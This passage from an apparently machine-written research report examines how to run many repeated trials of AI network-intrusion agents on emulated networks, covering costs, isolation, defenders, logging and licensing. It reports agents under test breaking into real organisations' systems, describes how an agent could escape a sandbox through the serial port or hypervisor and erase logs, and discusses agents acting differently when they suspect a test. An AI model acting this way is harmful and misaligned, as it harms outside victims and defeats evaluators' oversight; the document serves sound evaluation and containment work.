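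Running copies of the network in parallel is the only practical way to get enough long trials. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost \$429. At that pace, 84 trials would take 149 days one after another, or about a week with 20 copies. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and \$168. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may be its fastest run.) The copies must not slow each other down, because the network would behave differently on a crowded host. SpecterOps, a security company that helped AISI build its ranges, advertises many ranges at once as a service on its sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

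Building varied networks is the most time-consuming requirement. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. At that rate, one team would need more than 12 years to build 30 networks by hand. Software could generate variants much faster by changing the layout, the programs, the permissions and the location of useful files. But 30 variants of one design may share a weakness, and they would then count as far fewer than 30 independent networks.

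Recording has to be automatic because nobody can watch dozens of 15-hour runs. The record should contain every command and its output, the model's notes, the tokens and time used, and the network's traffic and logs. Researchers need this record to work out how an agent got through a network with no planned route, or whether an agent that stalled lacked the skill to continue or lost track of its plan.

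Active defenders were missing from both ranges. The Last Ones had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody investigated the alerts. Suppose an agent sets off 20 alerts during an attack and a security team correctly acts on each with a probability of 10%. The team would then stop the agent with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

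An agent that reliably solves the undefended network might therefore usually fail on a defended one, unless it learned to be quieter. AISI nevertheless calls its Zero Energy results a lower bound. Bigger budgets, better scaffolds or human help could improve an agent's performance on the range, but a good security team could make the same agent less successful in a real company. In repeated trials, the defender should, at least at first, be a program with fixed rules, because human defenders would learn the attack after a few runs.

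Isolation keeps the agent from attacking anything outside the experiment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident that AISI disclosed in August. The institute had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered the design of its tests. By October it could resume most of its testing.

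AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This is safer, but the agent can't look up a recent vulnerability or download a tool as a real attacker would. An experimenter could instead put copies of useful websites and software inside the emulation. Isolation would still depend on the same kind of settings that were wrong in Zero Energy's router. That mistake let the agent reach further into the experiment, and a similar one on an outward connection could let it reach the internet.

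## Whether the laboratory tools can host such trials

The US national laboratories have built AI agents that attack networks and others that defend them, but none appears to have published a large set of repeated trials in which an AI agent breaks into an emulated network. The case for using their tools in such trials therefore rests mostly on experiments the laboratories ran for other purposes.

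### Agents at the national laboratories

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has come closest to placing an AI agent on a network run by Sandia's software. Its Cyberwheel system trains defence agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to raise its score. Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, describe a defender that can set up decoy machines and cut off infected ones, with a score penalty for each action. The attacker follows a set sequence from scanning to damaging a machine. In their example, the attacker reaches a server on an undefended network but is diverted to a decoy when the trained agent defends it.

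This training takes place in a simulator, where each machine is a graph node with a list of services and known weaknesses. The attacker picks a technique that matches the list, and no exploit runs.

The design for testing the trained agents uses FIREWHEEL. One module converts the simulator's network description into a FIREWHEEL plugin, another sends commands to the attacker's and defender's virtual machines, and a third converts the emulator's logs into the format the agents were trained on. In 2024, Oesch and colleagues still listed the move from simulator to emulator as future work.

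*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) lists an emulator among Cyberwheel's features, but later users have mostly relied on its simulator. A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) study, *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), used a simulated network of one router, three subnets and five hosts. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) moved agents trained in Cyberwheel to two other simulators and left the full emulation results for later.

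PNNL has also used a language model to carry out attacks. Its agent, ALOHA, runs on Anthropic's Claude and works with Caldera, a MITRE program that automates known attack techniques. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and ALOHA rebuilds it and runs it against the target. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports a test on a model of a water treatment plant, where rebuilding and defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours. PNNL estimates that the same work would usually take weeks.

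Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that the test used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025. In one run, a tool for getting past a Windows security prompt failed, and the model switched to another known method. Neither account gives the number of runs or a success rate. ALOHA worked from a description of the attack, so the test measured how quickly it could reproduce a known intrusion, which is a different task from finding its own way in.

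Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office released a testbed called Stormbreaker in July 2026. According to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one part of a test at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the target environment, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement contains no results and doesn't describe the networks.

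Sandia's published work on AI for the power grid is about defence. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to prepare data for a program that detects and locates attacks on the grid. The system reached 95% accuracy, up from 85% for an earlier version that used data the team had prepared by hand. The article doesn't mention attackers in minimega, phenix or SCEPTRE networks. The laboratories may have done more in private. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) suggests that a public project is a sign of greater unpublished progress.

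### Room for the copies

A company network of 50 machines with 4 GB of memory each needs 200 GB. Forty-two copies would have 2,100 machines and need 8.4 TB, which is less memory than the million tiny Linux guests on Hyperion used in 2010. Eleven hosts with 1 TB each could hold all the copies, with up to four on each host, and Sandia runs Emulytics on clusters of hundreds of servers. FIREWHEEL was originally required to support more than 100,000 endpoints, almost fifty times as many as the copies would have.

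Providing enough processing power is harder than providing enough memory, because an intruder's activity keeps processors busy. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) points out that the computation an emulation needs grows with the size of the network and the complexity of its applications. An agent that steals a password hash may try billions of passwords against it, which can occupy every processor in its virtual machine for hours. The experimenter can put that virtual machine on a separate host, as minimega allows, so the guessing doesn't slow down the company's servers.

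### The same starting state

minimega's snapshots and namespaces give each trial fresh disks and a separate network. FIREWHEEL was designed for repeatable experiments as well, so rebuilding the network is one of the best-supported parts of the case.

Windows networks are harder to reset exactly because their machines depend on each other and on having clocks that agree. By default, Active Directory rejects the usual kind of login if two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. A guest that resumes from saved memory may have an old clock and be unable to log in this way until it corrects the time. Each machine also changes its own account password about every 30 days. If an experimenter restores one desktop from an old image but leaves the server alone, the two may no longer agree on that password. It is safer to reset all the machines together and let the network settle before checking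 the starting state.

The tools can't reset a model that runs on its developer's servers. If the developer updates the model during a study, later trials test a different agent on the same network. Experimenters should therefore use a fixed version of the model and record which one.

### Overload caused by the agent

Sandia's overload test can find how many copies of an experiment a host can run before the results change. It worked well for scripted scans, which put almost the same load on the host every time. An agent might scan one server in the first trial and the entire network in the second, so a number of copies that is safe in one trial may be too many in another.

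Discarding the overloaded trials would bias the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 30 quiet attempts and 3 of 12 noisy ones. Its success rate is 18 out of 42, or 43%. If the noisy attempts overload the host and the experimenter throws them out, the rate rises to 50%. Repeating the discarded trials doesn't solve this, because the agent may choose a quieter approach the next time.

The safer course is to provide enough hardware for the busiest trial, for instance by giving each network its own host. A team can then replay the commands from the busiest trials on a larger host. If the replay produces the same result, overload probably didn't determine the outcome.

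### Realism, and flaws nobody planted

Emulation has an important advantage over simulation for testing capable agents, because a guest contains flaws that the experimenter doesn't know about. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that the two Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research" on Zero Energy. An agent can't discover a new flaw in a simulator such as Cyberwheel, which contains only the weaknesses its developers listed.

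The best objection is that nobody has checked whether an agent's success on a laboratory emulation matches its success on the real network. Sandia and Texas A&M validated a port scan with a few industrial devices, but an intrusion involves much more. A direct check would run the same agent on a physical office network and on its emulated copy. About 42 trials on each would be enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one, but could miss a smaller difference.

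The emulated machines may also have weaker defences, as they did on Zero Energy, where AISI ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines. minimega can run its guests directly on physical hosts, which removes one layer of virtualization. But Credential Guard, one of the protections AISI switched off, relies on a small hypervisor inside Windows, so a team would have to test whether it works properly in minimega's guests.

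Industrial equipment is harder to copy. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gave two advanced models access to an isolated laboratory with real controllers, a motor and a robot arm. The agents met their goals in all eight scenarios, with a person approving each exploit and each physical action. In one trial, they took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to acting in the control zone.

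One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in another test a local control setting prevented the agents from starting the motor remotely. SCEPTRE's virtual field devices would reproduce these obstacles only if the experimenter had programmed them. Without them, an emulation would make the attack look easier than it is.

### Defenders and users

minimega and phenix don't include a security team, but they can host one. For the first trials, a simple program could read Snort's alerts and cut off any machine that causes five of them in an hour.

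Researchers elsewhere have tried more flexible defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment in which one language model attacks a network while others defend and change it. The attacker gets an entry point and a list of goals, but no script. The experiment compares the attacker's performance on the defended network with its performance on an undefended one.

The defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained in a simulator, because training on virtual machines would have taken too long, and then worked on a virtual network with both attackers and ordinary users. Cyberwheel's design has the same two stages, and its planned FIREWHEEL emulator could supply defenders for trials of attackers.

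A defender that makes its own decisions adds another source of variation, so the experimenter needs more trials to measure the attacker. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because an attacker that succeeds in 60% of trials may simply be facing a poor defender. The experimenter can measure the defender's skill by running a known scripted attack against it.

Simulating users is less of a technical problem, since the laboratories already have programs that operate real applications. The experimenter still has to choose how often the simulated users log in, open links or report something odd.

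### Recording what happened

An experimenter can use minimega's recording and file-copying commands to test for success at the end of a trial, for instance by comparing the agent's answer with a password stored on the target server. Measuring partial progress takes more planning. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores an agent by the ones it reaches.

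An intruder with administrator rights inside a guest can stop minimega's agent program, delete the Windows logs or encrypt its traffic. The traffic recordings on the host would survive, though encrypted traffic shows only which machines communicated and when. Sandia National Laboratories offers a tool called CHIRP that tracks and records attacks by examining virtual machines from outside, through the hypervisor. In its description, Sandia lists CHIRP beside minimega but doesn't say whether they work together.

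The log of the model's commands is the most useful record and the easiest to protect. If the scaffold runs outside the emulated network, it can save each command before passing it on, and the intruder can't reach the file.

### Reaching the model and nothing else

A language model usually runs on its developer's servers, which machines on a sealed network can't reach. *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (2023) describes a workaround. The attacker's machine was a container with ordinary hacking tools. A controller outside the container network exchanged messages with the model, passed its commands into the container and collected the output, so the attacker's machine didn't need its own connection to the model.

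minimega has the parts for the same arrangement:

1. The scaffold runs on a separate control machine, whose firewall allows one outside connection, to the model's developer.
2. The model replies with a command, such as an Nmap scan.
3. The scaffold runs `cc exec` to send the command to the attacker's guest through the virtual serial port.
4. The guest runs the command on the emulated network, which has no route to the internet.
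5. The scaffold collects the output and sends it to the model.

The scaffold must treat each of the agent's replies as text for the guest. If a bug in the scaffold ran a reply as a command on the control machine, the agent would have access to a computer with an outside connection.

The agent may gain full control of its guest and send malformed messages through the serial port to minimega, which normally runs with administrator rights on the host. A flaw in how minimega reads these messages, or in the hypervisor, could let the agent take over the host. Namespaces offer little protection against this because Sandia designed them for users who cooperate. The hosts should therefore be on their own physical network, with no connection to the laboratory's other systems and no passwords that work elsewhere.

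In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into real organisations' systems, and AISI describes its own August incident as one of several across the sector. US agencies responded in October with voluntary guidance on securing test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

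A laboratory can remove the outside connection by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. It can't do this with most of the strongest models, because their developers don't release the files. PNNL ran ALOHA's attacks in what it calls a siloed, offline environment. In their accounts, neither PNNL nor Anthropic explains how the agent exchanged messages with Claude.

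### What 42 trials cost

Suppose a team runs 42 trials of ten hours each on the 50-machine network, with one copy per host. The total is

$$42 \times 10 = 420\ \text{host-hours}.$$

The team needs ten hours with 42 hosts or 17.5 days with one host, which is 420 host-hours either way.

Emulation runs in real time, so the team can't shorten the guests' part of a trial, but a faster model would shorten the rest. If the model spends seven of the ten hours writing its replies, doubling its speed would cut the trial to six and a half hours.

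The team could also pause the guests while the model computes its next step. This frees processors for other copies but doesn't free memory or shorten the trial. It also stops the defenders and users, so an agent that takes an hour to choose a step would seem to them to have acted at once.

The model's cost depends heavily on which model the team tests. Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones took about ten hours, cost roughly \$80 and completed 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI figures quoted in Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. The table scales that run and AISI's median runs on Zero Energy to 42 trials. It assumes that each network fits on one host, which rents for \$4 an hour.

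| Model and range | Hours per trial | Host-hours for 42 trials | Hosts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 10 | 420 | \$1,700 | \$3,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 15.4 | 647 | \$2,600 | \$7,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 42.6 | 1,789 | \$7,200 | \$18,000 |

The model costs two to three times as much as the hosts in each case. Real totals could be higher, because a few very long runs raise the average without changing the median. With an inexpensive open model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, at \$1.19 a run, the tokens for 42 trials would cost about \$50, a small fraction of the price of the hosts.

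Both costs are small compared with labour. Zero Energy took five months to build. If one engineer had done all the work at an assumed \$15,000 a month, the labour would have cost \$75,000, about fifteen times as much as the hosts and tokens in the table's first row. A team recovers that cost by using the network many times or by generating variants of it automatically.

Testing many settings multiplies the host time required. Comparing three prompts, two sets of tools and four networks involves 24 combinations. Ten trials of each, at ten host-hours a trial, would take 2,400 host-hours.

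Another possibility is to replace the network with a model trained on its behaviour. *Toward World Models for Network Defense* describes small language models fine-tuned on data from MITRE's network emulations to imitate how a network responds in a given scenario. Such a model isn't tied to real time. But it can only imitate behaviour similar to its training data, so an agent that discovers a new flaw might get an invented response.

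### Ranges that become too easy, and agents that recognise a test

AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on every attempt, and when agents always succeed, the success rate can't show which one is better.

Time and cost remain informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50, roughly a third of its median time and cost. These differences matter because a defender has less time to react to a faster intruder.

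The other remedy is to make the network harder, as Stormbreaker does with its scenarios. Scenario files in phenix suit this approach. One version might add monitoring on every desktop, the next might remove old passwords from shared files, and a third might make administrators use separate accounts. The defence introduced in the first version that the agent fails to solve is worth studying, though the experimenter needs repeated trials to rule out bad luck.

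A network hard enough to stop the best agent may be better protected than almost any real company, so its results measure the agent's limits. To estimate the danger to ordinary companies, a team needs a separate set of networks with common security mistakes.

Agents may also notice that a network is artificial. An emulated office might have virtual disks with telltale names, mailboxes with no history, or chat messages made of filler text. If the trial measures what an agent can do, noticing this distorts the result only when the agent holds back or exploits the test, for example by searching for a planted password. A trial of whether the agent follows its instructions is more easily distorted. An agent might stay within its permitted addresses because it suspects someone is watching, or ignore the limit because it believes nothing on the network is real.

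Experimenters can read the agent's notes for remarks about being tested, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. A better check is to compare its behaviour in two versions of the same network, one with obvious signs of emulation and one with as many of them removed as possible. If the agent behaves the same way in both, the removed signs probably have little influence, although signs that remain in both versions could still affect it.

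### Cloud, containers and commercial ranges

A team without its own cluster could rent each machine separately from a cloud provider. This gives it almost unlimited copies, and saved disk images let it reset them. However, the provider controls the hosts, so the team can't see how busy they are. Large providers' virtual networks also don't carry broadcast messages, which go to every machine on a local network. Intruders on Windows office networks often answer these messages to trick other computers into revealing password hashes. A minimega VLAN carries broadcasts as an ordinary office switch does, so the team can get around this limitation by renting whole physical machines and running minimega on them.

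Container testbeds fit more copies on each host, but they lack Windows machines and isolate the agent less strongly. They are suitable for testing attacks on web servers and other Linux programs. NASim, a simulator that *Crossing the Cyber Divide* uses, can also build its networks from Docker containers and attack them with real exploits.

Companies also rent out complete ranges. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tested AI attackers on ranges from the company CYBER RANGES that had no link to the internet or to working networks. Renting saves months of building, but the team depends on the company's scenarios and on its assurances about overload and resets, which the team may not be able to check.

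| Platform | Copies | Realism | Overload | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimega on a team's own cluster | Limited by the cluster | Windows, Linux and broadcast traffic | The team can measure it | The team has to build it |
| Separate cloud machines | Almost unlimited | Windows and Linux, no broadcast traffic | Hidden from the team | Depends on network settings |
| Containers | Many on each host | Linux only | The team can measure it | Shared kernel |
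| Commercial range | Depends on the contract | Depends on the scenario | Often hidden from the team | Managed by the company |
| Physical laboratory | Usually one | Highest | Rarely a problem | The team has to build it |

The laboratory tools have the clearest advantage when a team needs Windows machines, wants to inspect the hosts and plans hundreds of trials. For a few dozen trials on a standard network, a commercial range may cost less because it is already built. Physical laboratories like Booz Allen's are more useful for checking a few of the emulated results, particularly for industrial equipment.

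### Access, licences and skill

Sandia's software is now largely open source and no longer hard to obtain. According to Sandia Lab News, outside academics had to work at Sandia or connect to its systems remotely until Purdue University became the first to receive minimega for teaching and research across the institution.

The disk images are a larger obstacle because minimega's open-source licence doesn't cover the Windows machines it runs. Microsoft's free evaluation copies of Windows Server expire after 180 days, and resetting the disk doesn't extend that period. A year-long study would need either paid licences or a new image halfway through, which would change the starting state. Security products and industrial software have their own licence terms, as the team with the virtual Siemens controller discovered.

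Building and maintaining the networks takes specialists. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes emulated scenarios as hard to configure and keep running. A trial of an AI intrusion agent needs people who understand Windows administration, attacks, statistics and the emulator, and few university groups have all of them.

Getting access to the model can be just as difficult. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A team that uses the public versions may measure how often they refuse to attack rather than whether they can. To test their capability, the team needs an agreement with the developer, as PNNL had with Anthropic. Anthropic says neither side could have run the water plant experiment alone, since Anthropic had the model and PNNL had the plant.
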